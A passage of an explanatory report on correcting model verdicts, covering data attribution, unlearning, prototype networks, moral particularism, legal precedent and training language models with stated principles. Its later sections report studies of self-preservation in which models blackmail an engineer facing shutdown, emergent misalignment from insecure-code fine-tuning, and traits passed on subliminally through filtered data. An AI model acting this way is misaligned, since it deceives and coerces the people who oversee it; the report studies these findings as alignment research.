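The same additions did no harm in matched runs where the original ranking was right. But the experimenters already knew which ranking was wrong and where to look, and finding that out is usually the hard part of an audit.

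In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of cars marked with a small patch, and it came to rely on the patch. Adding the patch to pictures of other objects changed 33.5% of its classifications, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without patched cars. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on unpatched cars and on correctly labelled pictures of other objects with the patch, which reduced the rate to about 10%. Training on the same pictures without the patches reduced it to about 25%. The counterexamples were clearly better than ordinary extra data, but the repaired network was still about eight times as sensitive to the patch as the network trained without patched cars.

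Removing bad training examples is the other option. Attribution methods can suggest which ones to remove, and Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested a method that also estimates what each example does to a model's behaviour. They studied how a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, decides whether to refuse a request. The method has four steps:

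1. Pick 75 internal features of the network that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, and label them.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the network's tendency to refuse from those features.
3. Take one small training step on a single example and measure how the features and the tendency to refuse change.
4. Calculate how those changes would alter the weights in the formula.

Some examples had effects that seemed unrelated to their content. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also weakened the link between requests about copyright and refusal.

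The researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. They then repeated the training without the examples their method flagged, once with an automatic cut-off and once after people had reviewed the flags. Another language model judged the answers to 200 test requests.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Refusals that were warranted |
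|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| Fine-tuned on all 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Without automatically flagged examples | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Without flagged examples that people also rejected | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Human review produced the gain of 4.5 percentage points, or nine requests out of 200. On a set of 5,000 requests, scored by the probability of refusal, the gain was 2.4 points. Removing the examples mostly undid damage from the fine-tuning, since the model had been slightly more accurate beforehand. However, before fine-tuning it had also missed many more harmful requests.

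Habibi and colleagues also point out that they didn't compare this with removing the same number of examples at random, and that they trained each version only once. Their linear formula predicted refusals with only 64% to 70% accuracy, so it missed much of what the network does. The result is a good reason to use attribution to decide which examples people should read, but it doesn't yet show that the method picks better examples than chance.

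### Can a network unlearn a case?

*Machine unlearning* means removing the effect of chosen examples from a trained network. The ideal result is the network that the developers would have got by training without those examples. They can achieve this exactly if they prepare before training. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues divided the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' votes. To delete an example, the developers retrain only the model whose part contained it. If the bank did this, it could remove G with a fraction of the usual computation, though each model would learn from fewer loans.

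Approximate methods adjust the weights of a finished network instead, and can leave much of the knowledge in place. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a then-leading method meant to remove hazardous knowledge from language models. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples brought most of that knowledge back. A network that no longer gives a wrong verdict may therefore still contain what produced it, and later training can bring the verdict back. A bank that fine-tunes its model every month would need to retest old repairs after each update.

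### Removing a prototype

Prototype networks seem easier to correct, because a person can look at a prototype and reject it. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPDebug, a tool for doing this. The user sees the training images that best match each prototype and can mark a match as irrelevant, such as a patch of sky in a photograph of a bird. The tool saves the marked patch as a forbidden concept. The user can also mark good matches for the network to keep.

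The network then trains further with a penalty for responding to the forbidden patches:

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\max_{p\in P_y,\;f\in F_y}\text{act}(p,f)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ holds the prototypes of class $y$, and $F_y$ holds its forbidden patches. The term $\text{act}(p,f)$ is the similarity score between prototype $p$ and forbidden patch $f$, and the penalty depends on the highest remaining score in each class. It continues to apply during later training to discourage the network from relearning the same shortcut. A corresponding term rewards responses to patches the user wants to keep.

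In a test with five species of bird, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of three species. After three corrections, one for each colour, the network did as well on clean test photographs as one trained without the squares. Shortcuts that occurred naturally in the photographs were harder to remove. When users rejected a prototype of tree branches for one species, the network replaced it with a prototype of a chain that also appeared in the photographs. The users accepted every prototype after two rounds of corrections.

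Networks often identify COVID-19 on chest X-rays from marks on the image instead of the lungs. Several rounds of correction raised one network's F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement, though the network still performs poorly. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that with any penalty-based method, the network can keep using a prototype despite the penalty. In their experiments, prototypes that users had tried to remove with a penalty often kept some weight in the final decision. Setting the weight to zero without retraining does remove the prototype, but it reduces accuracy.

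Their alternative keeps the network and its prototypes fixed and looks at all the final-layer weights $w$ that fit the training data nearly as well as the best ones, $w^*$. These lie approximately inside an ellipsoid:

$$\tfrac12 (w-w^*)^{\top}H(w-w^*)\le \theta-\ell(w^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, as in influence functions, $\ell(w^*)$ is the lowest loss, and $\theta$ is the highest loss that the developers will accept. Removing prototype $j$ means requiring $w_j=0$, which leaves a flat slice of the ellipsoid. Any point on the slice is a network that ignores the prototype and still fits the training data. If no point in the ellipsoid has $w_j=0$, no such network exists and the program warns the user.

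In a user study, 31 people removed an average of 81 prototypes each from a bird classifier that had learned to rely on coloured squares. The table gives the average computing time and change in accuracy for each removal method.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
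| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8, but with very large variation |
| Choose from the ellipsoid | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |

The warning can be hard to interpret. When Donnelly and colleagues cleaned up a skin-cancer classifier, they removed 9 of its 21 prototypes and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned them against removing a tenth, which also looked irrelevant. When they removed it anyway as a test, accuracy fell to 57.9%, which they take as a sign that the warning worked. But the program measures fit to the training data, so it would give the same warning about a shortcut that greatly improves that fit. If the test images share the shortcut, removing it would lower accuracy on them too. To tell whether the prototype is useful or a shortcut, someone has to test the network on images without the suspected shortcut.

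Removing a prototype also changes how the network uses the others. In one example, the weight on a quite different prototype roughly doubled, so the user needs to recheck the remaining prototypes after each removal.

### When a few examples change much more

The warthog example had small effects on unrelated requests. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a far larger effect, which they named *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples whose answers contained computer code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers, including statements that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave no such answers.

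In a control experiment, users asked for the flawed code for a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the broad change didn't appear. So the content of the bad answers can't fully explain the change, and what they implied about the model's intentions probably mattered. An auditor who judges each case by its verdict alone would miss this, because the same answers had different effects on the model in different contexts.

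Narrow errors don't always spread so far. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. They multiplied the answers to problems about percentages, ratios and fractions by 1.25 and left the other answers alone. Accuracy fell from 67% to about 6% on the altered kinds of problem, and from 77% to about 70% on the rest. Most of the damage was to the altered kinds, though a drop of about seven points elsewhere is not trivial. They tested only mathematics, so the model's answers to other questions may also have changed. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought training was going well.

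Filtering the examples doesn't always prevent a trait from spreading. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment with a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on the remaining numbers, still gave misaligned answers to some unrelated questions.

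The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the trait seems to depend on details that only a closely related network picks up. A person reading the lists would find nothing to delete. Case-level correction is therefore at risk when developers use a faulty model to write or label the training data for its replacement. Removing every visibly wrong case may not be enough, and labels from people or an unrelated model are safer.

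### Checking a repair

A correct verdict on the target case is weak evidence that a repair is good, because even the disastrous addition of M produces one. A more complete check has five parts.

1. **The target.** Run the corrected model on the case that prompted the repair. For a language model, include rewordings, since it may have learned only the exact text.
2. **Its neighbours.** Test situations very similar to the target, including contrast cases. The panel should give its verdicts on these before it sees the model's. For P, the applicant at (3,5) belongs here.
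3. **Distant cases.** Test situations that the repair shouldn't affect. This would catch the loan to the applicant with no income and a debt of 10. After fine-tuning on code, it should include questions about other subjects.
4. **All changed verdicts.** Run the old and new models on the same large collection of situations and list every difference. The collection needs no reference verdicts in advance, because the panel judges only the differences.
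5. **A comparison.** Make a similar change that shouldn't help, such as removing the same number of random cases, and count how many verdicts it changes. For a network, also retrain with no change to the data, to measure random variation.

The panel needs the list of changed verdicts as well as the overall accuracy. If a repair corrects 20 verdicts and spoils 20 others, accuracy stays the same, but 20 people have lost a correct decision. When the list is too long to read, the panel can review a random sample. If it finds no bad changes in a sample of 100, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the changes are bad. The sample could still miss a rare but serious error, so the panel should also read the changes farthest from the repair's target, where there is the least reason for a verdict to change.

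## Can a verdict be revised without a principle?

The panel approved M without citing a rule, and the bank can record the new verdict without one. But the bank still refuses D, whose scores are identical, and if asked why, it will say that M has a guarantor. If a guarantor helps M, it presumably helps other people too, which would mean the panel was relying on an unwritten principle. Moral philosophers have argued about this inference for decades, and one of them trained neural networks to test it.

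### How could anyone learn right from wrong without a pattern?

Generalists think that principles are the best way to understand morality, and particularists deny this. W. D. Ross took a position between the two in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thought that some kinds of act, such as acts of gratitude, always have something in their favour, but that there was no point in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. In this report's terms, he accepted contributory standards and rejected total ones.

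Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects both. His main argument is *holism* about reasons, the view that the same fact can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. That a remark would be funny is sometimes a reason to make it and sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Other facts can also change a reason's strength. In an example from *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism*, the risk that a woman will die cancels the usual reason against stealing, while suffering without any danger of death only weakens it. Having a guarantor could also matter differently from case to case, since one who has pledged the same savings to ten other borrowers adds nothing to an application, and one whose name appears on a string of defaulted loans may count against it. Dancy does allow a feature to have a default direction, which other facts can reverse.

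Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object to particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argue that people learn right from wrong from a limited number of examples, and can reliably judge new acts only if right acts have something in common that the examples reveal. The generalist can call that shared pattern a principle. Without it, there would be nothing to learn, and getting new cases right would be luck. The pattern must also be more than a function that lists a verdict for every set of facts, because nobody could learn an endless list from a few examples.

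Dancy's reply, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, came out in 1999, a year before the book containing the objection. He suggested that neural networks might show how such learning works. A network follows rules, such as the procedure for adjusting its weights, but none is a moral rule. In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland also looks to neural networks for a new account of how people store and apply moral knowledge. Much larger networks have since learned from moral examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi, the model mentioned earlier, generalised well to new situations after training on people's moral judgments.

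A generalist can accept all of this. The disagreement is about whether a network that generalises has learned a principle that nobody has stated.

### Classifying and reclassifying

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) built a network to explore Dancy's suggestion. His simulations showed that a network might classify non-trivial cases without moral principles, but that reclassification (changing the verdict on a case that already has one) was "more problematic".

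Philosophers often use contrast cases to change each other's minds. In a famous example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), you wake up in hospital connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Music lovers kidnapped you to save him. Thomson argues that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman pregnant from rape may have an abortion, because in both cases force has made one life depend on another. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills the fetus.

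A simplified version has two cases that differ only in whether Jill kills Jack or lets him die. In both, her reason is to free herself from a burden that other people imposed on her. Suppose someone judges that Jill may let Jack die but may not kill him, and then notices how alike the cases are. That person can permit both, forbid both, or decide that the difference between killing and letting die justifies the different verdicts.

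A simple classifier can't make this choice, because it produces one verdict at a time and no part of it detects a tension between two verdicts. A programmer can retrain it on a new verdict, but then it is the programmer who has revised the verdict. A person who makes the choice has to take a view on whether killing is worse than letting die, and that view applies to more people than Jack and Jill. Others will expect her to judge the next pair of cases the same way or explain why they are different. Revising a verdict therefore seems to require stating what makes the difference, even if classifying a case doesn't.

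However, someone might compare the two cases, become certain that the killing is worse, and be unable to explain why. A loan officer could react the same way to the files on D and M. *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases* (2016) gives particularists some support, using John Dewey's account of imagination to argue that people can learn from invented cases in a way that fits Dancy's view. So a person may be able to revise a verdict without stating a reason, but she can't tell anyone how far the revision should extend. When the bank added P as an approval, six other verdicts changed. The panel had given no reason for approving P, so it would have to judge those six individually.

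### A killing that resembled the permissible cases

*Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes Guarini's network from the first section, which gives a closer look at what a classifier learns from moral cases. The network processes a description one phrase at a time: who acts, whether they kill or allow to die, who dies, and then any motives and consequences. It has 24 hidden units, plus 24 context units that keep a copy of the hidden units' values so that the network processes each new phrase together with what came before. The target output is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Guarini found that the network learned far better when he trained it to give a verdict as each description came in, instead of waiting for the last phrase.

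He built a version of Thomson's comparison into the training verdicts. Four training cases involved allowing someone to die and escaping an imposed burden, and he labelled them all permissible. Four involved killing and escaping an imposed burden, and he labelled them all impermissible. The network gave the same verdicts on the 33 test cases of each kind.

In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this killing as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to. But when Guarini measured distances in the network's internal space, the case was closer to the group of permissible cases than to the impermissible group.

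He used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes account of how spread out a group is:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of hidden-unit values for the case, $\mu$ is the group's average, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies within the group and how much the values vary together. When each case has only one value, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between the case and the group's average. Suppose a case is 4 units from the average of each of two groups, and the standard deviation is 4 in the first group and 1 in the second. Its Mahalanobis distance is then 1 from the first group and 4 from the second.

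To explain the result, Guarini needed to know how each phrase affected the verdict. The network classified a killing with no motive or consequence as impermissible. He then replaced the verb with a blank, a code the network had never received in training, so that the description read "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results." The network classified this as permissible. Killing therefore seemed to count against an act and escaping a burden to count for it.

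The network uses one set of weights to turn phrases into hidden values and another to turn hidden values into a verdict. On Guarini's reading, killing counts against permissibility and escaping a burden counts for it in both sets, but their relative strength changes. Escaping the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden values, which puts the case near the permissible group, but the killing outweighs escaping the burden in the output. He calls this a weak contributory standard, under which a feature always contributes in the same direction but by varying amounts.

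A strict holist could reply that "killing to escape a burden" counts against the act as an indivisible whole. Guarini answers that this would leave the layout of the internal space unexplained. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people each tended to move cases towards the impermissible end of the main axis, while self-defence, escaping a burden and relieving extreme suffering tended to move them towards the other end. If only whole combinations counted, there would be no reason to expect single phrases to shift cases so regularly.

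### Does the network really use a standard?

Guarini calls his network "toy-like", and it has only 57 units and 18 possible phrases. He defends simple models because they are precise enough to criticise, and this one makes several weaknesses in his reading easy to see.

The case descriptions are already divided into features. Killing and escaping a burden have separate codes, so it isn't surprising that the network responds to them separately. In a real file, someone first has to notice that a detail such as the guarantor matters.

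Guarini labelled every killing to escape a burden impermissible and every corresponding letting die permissible, so a network could hardly fit the verdicts without becoming sensitive to the difference between killing and letting die. The result shows that a network can learn something like a contributory standard, but not that it has to. Networks with hidden units can also learn patterns such as "one or the other but not both", in which whether each feature counts for or against a verdict depends on the other feature. A fairer test of Dancy's suggestion would use training verdicts in which some features count for an action in some cases and against it in others, to see whether the network still generalised.

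The analyst calculates the Mahalanobis distance. The network never does, and its output weights put the burden case on the impermissible side. If the permissible cases are more scattered, that alone could make the burden case close to them by this measure. Guarini accepts that another measure could give a different result, but replies that his general point would still hold, because any measure of overall similarity has to depend on the parts of a case.

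The blank is also a set of numbers that the network has never processed, and a different blank might push the verdict the other way. The result for the bare killing is less independent than it looks, because training on unfinished descriptions probably gave the network practice with that exact opening. A more convincing test would swap "kills" for "allows to die" in every description and check whether killing ever moved the output towards permissible, since even one clear reversal would count against a fixed direction.

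A particularist could make a further reply even if the network passed that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right or wrong from principles that merely guide people well. The tendencies in Guarini's network depend on 59 verdicts that he chose, so they don't explain why any act is right or wrong, but they might still be useful guides. Similarly, a bank could use "a guarantor counts in favour" to remind officers what to look for, without believing that it holds in every case.

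Guarini also has arguments that don't depend on the network. If features had no tendency to count one way rather than the other, nothing a person learned about killing in one case would apply to the next, and she would have to store every verdict separately. This is Jackson, Pettit and Smith's objection again, and it seems decisive against the most radical kind of holism. But Dancy's default directions give a learner something to carry from one case to another.

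Guarini argues against Dancy by comparing three versions of a story in which a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, trapping many people. They can escape by killing him in the first version, by gravely wounding him in the second, and by asking him to exert himself a little in the third. The killing seems morally closer to the wounding than to the request. If the need to save everyone had cancelled the reason against killing, the killing would be as innocent as the request. So that reason apparently still counts, even though the lives saved outweigh it. Guarini acknowledges that Dancy's view can allow for this too. The story shows that a reason still counts against an act in one case, whereas a contributory standard requires it to do so in every case outside some list of exceptions.

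The length of that list matters to Guarini, who calls a standard *surveyable* if a person can use it as a premise in practical reasoning. In a footnote to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) gives 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes as an exaggerated example of a principle that is too long, and suspects that even one volume would be too long. "Breaking a promise counts against an act, unless keeping it was impossible" is clearly short enough. But a network might need its features to have strong tendencies in order to learn, and those tendencies might have more exceptions than anybody could list. Guarini thinks such a network would give some support to both sides, though he doesn't claim that his own is an example. It would also be a problem for an auditor, because even if a computer could apply a standard that long, a panel couldn't read it to check whether it was right.

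### Does an analogy need a rule?

Lawyers face a similar question when they argue from precedent. In *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996), the legal scholar Scott Brewer argued that a sound legal analogy involves a rule. On his account, the lawyer thinks of a rule that would explain the precedent and cover the new case, tests the rule against other cases and the reasons behind it, and then deduces the verdict. Brewer called those who deny the deductive step "mystics".

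His argument is partly that any two cases have infinitely many things in common. For instance, to adapt Guarini's example, neither D nor M is identical to one fish, or to two fish, or to three. So something must pick out the similarities that matter. Guarini agrees that this requires general constraints on relevance, but not that it requires a total standard. The constraint "a guarantor counts in favour" makes guarantors relevant to the bank's decision but doesn't determine the verdict on any applicant.

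Horty's *reason model* of precedent works in this way. Unlike the result model, it records the reason that a court gave. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, describe each case by its *factors*, legally relevant facts that each favour one side. A decision $c$ has three parts: the set $s$ of all factors present, the outcome, and the court's reason $X$, which consists of some or all of the factors that favour that outcome. The decision ranks a winning set of factors $Y$ above a losing set $Y'$ under this condition:

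$$Y' <_c Y \iff X\subseteq Y\ \text{ and }\ Y'\subseteq s_{\text{against}}$$

The set $s_{\text{against}}$ contains the factors in the case that favoured the losing side. The court's reason outweighs this whole set. Later courts may decide as they like, as long as no set of factors ends up ranked both above and below another.

In one trade secrets example, the defendant obtained a secret by deceiving the plaintiff. The plaintiff had taken security measures but had also told outsiders the secret, and the information was available elsewhere. The court found for the plaintiff and gave the deception as its reason. Suppose a later defendant deceives a plaintiff who took no security measures, and the information is again available elsewhere. The reason model requires this plaintiff to win, because the earlier court didn't rely on the security measures. The result model leaves the case open, because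 the security measures strengthened the earlier plaintiff's case and this plaintiff took none.

A court *distinguishes* a precedent when it points to a relevant difference and decides the new case the other way. Suppose the bank refused D because of heavy debt, and D also had a low income and nothing in favour of the loan. That decision doesn't bind the bank in the case of M, who has the same two problems but also has a guarantor. The bank may approve M and give the guarantor as its reason. From then on, a guarantor outweighs low income and heavy debt together, so the bank must approve the next applicant who has a guarantor and only those two problems. If a later applicant has also defaulted before, the bank may distinguish M and refuse. It then follows something like "approve people with guarantors unless they have defaulted", although nobody had to think of the exception in advance.

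Liu and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent in this sense exactly when some classifier over all possible combinations of factors fits the decisions and respects every factor's direction. So a bank that decides consistently case by case never commits itself to a contradiction, but there may be no short rule that describes its decisions.

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty propose building ethical knowledge for machines in this way in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). People decide particular cases, give their reasons, and keep each decision consistent with earlier ones, instead of writing a complete moral theory. Different people can contribute, and the system gains priorities as cases are added. This suits problems like M's, where a new fact comes to light. Like the a fortiori check, the method still relies on contributory standards.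 The order of decisions can also matter, because where the precedents leave both outcomes open, the first decision binds later ones, even if the opposite would have been just as reasonable.

Distinguishing a precedent also leaves the old verdict in place, which is right for D but wrong for G. To correct G, the bank has to overrule it. Norbert Paulo discusses both moves in *Casuistry as Common Law Morality* (2015). Casuistry is a method of settling doubtful moral cases by comparing them with clear ones, called paradigms. Critics complain that the method ties people to conventional opinions. Paulo replies that casuists should generally follow their paradigms, but can distinguish or overrule them as courts do.

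It can be hard to know which verdict to overrule. In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2020), Paulo considers people who notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, look for a relevant difference, and change one of the verdicts if they can't find any. He observes that most supporters of reasoning from cases don't explain clearly how to resolve such a conflict. Guarini suggests that similarity could help: if someone forbids an act that is closer to the acts she permits than to the others she forbids, she may reason from the permitted acts to a new verdict on it. Similarity is a sensible way to choose cases for review, but it shouldn't settle the verdict. If it did, the bank should change M back to a refusal, because M's recorded scores match D's.

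Another option is to choose the verdict that makes the whole set of cases most coherent. Guarini doubts that people could reason this way. With 100 cases, there are a million possible statements of the form "this case is more similar to that one than to the other", and using a truth table to check that they are all consistent would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps. However, a truth table is about the slowest method available, and computers have run the a fortiori check on thousands of records. Guarini's main point is about justification. If a program reports only that the file is more coherent with M approved, the panel has nothing to assess. It could assess a few relevant precedents and an explanation of the differences.

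### Four meanings of "without a general rule"

These arguments can seem to conflict more than they do, because people who say a correction needs no general rule may be ruling out different things. M could get the loan in four ways.

| What the bank changes or states | How it would repair M | Which arguments bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict only | A separate list returns "approve" for M's file and no other | The learning objection doesn't rule this out, but shows that a model needs more than stored verdicts to handle new applicants |
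| The similarity measure | The model takes guarantors into account when it compares applicants, and an approved case has one | The learning objection and the argument from endless similarities both call for something like this, and neural networks show that nobody has to state it |
| A contributory standard | "A guarantor counts in favour" | The argument from contrast cases and the reason model support it, and Dancy's holism opposes it |
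| A total standard | "Approve everyone who has a guarantor" | Brewer's argument supports it, while Ross, Dancy and the reason model all do without it |

A similarity measure can change without anyone stating a standard. Guarini imagines someone who knows that rape and slavery are both wrong but sees no other resemblance between them. After she learns the concept of autonomy, the two seem much more alike, since both prevent people from directing their own lives. She now has a new way of comparing cases, though she may not yet have put any principle into words. People can make this kind of change suddenly, but Guarini's network would need new descriptions of its old cases and further training.

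The panel can also test a contributory standard once it is stated. If the bank writes down that guarantors count in favour, an officer can look for applicants whose guarantors add nothing or count against them. Dancy's holism predicts that some exist. The bank can then distinguish those cases without withdrawing M's loan.

A contributory standard is no more help with P than reweighting income and debt was. It fixes only the direction in which each score counts, so the panel can't use it to decide whether an income of 4 makes up for a debt of 5. A total standard, such as a cut-off for each score, could settle this, but the panel hasn't agreed on one. Until it does, it has to judge P and similar applicants one at a time.

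## Do stated rules correct language models better than examples do?

If the bank replaced its nearest-neighbour model with a language model, it could correct the refusal of M by training the model on M's file with the right verdict, or by adding a written reason, such as "a guarantor counts in favour of approval". Philosophers disagree about whether a person can revise a verdict without a principle, but researchers can measure whether a written reason helps a model judge later applicants. A fair test would give the reason to only one of two versions of the model, train both on the same examples for the same amount of time, and test them on cases unlike the training cases. Few published experiments meet all these conditions.

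### An exact rule for addition

Stated rules have had their clearest success in arithmetic. After their leave-square-out experiment, Hu and colleagues tried *rule-following fine-tuning*. They included in the model's input a short program that adds two numbers digit by digit. The training answers quoted the line of the program that applied at each step and gave the new values of its variables. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models to give the sum directly, or to write out the working without the program.

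All the training sums used numbers of one to five digits, and the test sums used longer ones. On nine-digit numbers, Llama-2-7B was 91.1% accurate with the program and less than 40% accurate with the working alone. GPT-3.5 was trained on only 100 sums with the program and was more than 95% accurate on 12-digit numbers.

The rule may not account for all of the improvement, because the answers that quoted the program were also clearer worked examples. In a line of working such as "7+6+0=3", a model has to learn that the 0 is the digit carried from the previous column, whereas the program labels it. A model may also need more than 100 examples to learn an unfamiliar layout. GPT-3.5 did worse with the working than with direct answers until Hu and colleagues gave it 5,000 examples.

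Addition is also an unusually favourable subject, because its rule is a total standard. The bank's panel has no such rule for P.

### Teaching a model its policies

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar method for safety policies, which are less exact. The developers put the relevant policy into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They collect answers in which the model reasons about the policy in writing, then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts and answers. The model therefore has to learn both what the policy says and how to apply it. In a further training stage, a second model that can read the policies scores the answers.

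OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which takes a lot of data and leads to badly placed boundaries. Its o1 model, trained by the new method, resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models did, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 also differed from those models in many other ways, including general reasoning ability, so this comparison can't show how much the policies contributed.

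### Examples with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training sets for one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The tests put the model in fictional situations where it could protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical. In one, it works as an email agent, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of his affair that it could use to blackmail him.

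The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI always behaved well. They then made another set in which the AI also explained the ethics of its choice. To get these explanations, they included instructions about matters such as honesty and openness when generating the answers, then removed them before training.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
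|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%, because the results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. The extra instructions may have improved the answers in other ways, for example by making the AI more open with the people around it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of generally better answers. The result still fits the experiment on emergent misalignment, where the same insecure code had different effects depending on why the user had asked for it.

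The last row is the best evidence that what the model learned carried over to new situations. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader check for misaligned behaviour, ahead of both models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. An auditor who had used only the blackmail tests would have judged the three models about equally safe.

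In the final step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of Anthropic's *constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. But omitting the step removed both the constitution and a round of rewriting, and rewriting the answers without the constitution might also have helped.

### The same examples with different principles

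A cleaner test of a stated principle is to keep the examples identical and change only the principle. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed an AI's cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an AI preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

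M's approval is ambiguous in the same way. A model given only the approved file might learn that guarantors matter, or that an income of 3 is enough. A one-sentence explanation from the panel would resolve the ambiguity.

Li and colleagues then used documents about self-preservation to prepare two larger models for tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, so the tests were again very different from the training.

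| Model | No treatment | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% misaligned | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% misaligned | 14% | 7% |

The training in the middle column imitates the first stage of deliberative alignment. With enough of these examples, up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment without any documents. For that model, the main benefit of adding documents was to reduce the number of examples needed for a similar result to about a tenth. The documents themselves contained 41 million tokens, so the overall saving is smaller than the drop in examples suggests.

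Training a model on documents about how AIs behave doesn't always have the intended effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics and coding. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. In conversations, both copies trained on the documents behaved at least as well as the third, and in tests where the copies acted as agents, their behaviour did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by drawing attention to alignment, however the AIs in them behaved.

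That explanation can't account for the cheese result, where two sets of documents had different effects. OpenAI's documents also described fictional scenarios without stating how the model itself should behave, and no safety training followed. But Kutasov and colleagues got an effect partly from fiction, lowering one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't written about blackmail. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, and nobody has yet established which difference mattered.

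Google DeepMind tried both methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations improved results on every alignment test, while training on documents improved results on most of them. Early versions trained on the documents could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. So a model that can repeat the rule "a guarantor counts in favour" may still refuse M.

The examples also taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?", although the researchers wanted it to ask only when a question was unclear. Each training conversation they wrote was reasonable by itself, so a panel reviewing the conversations one at a time would have approved them all.

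### Rules, more rules, or reasons

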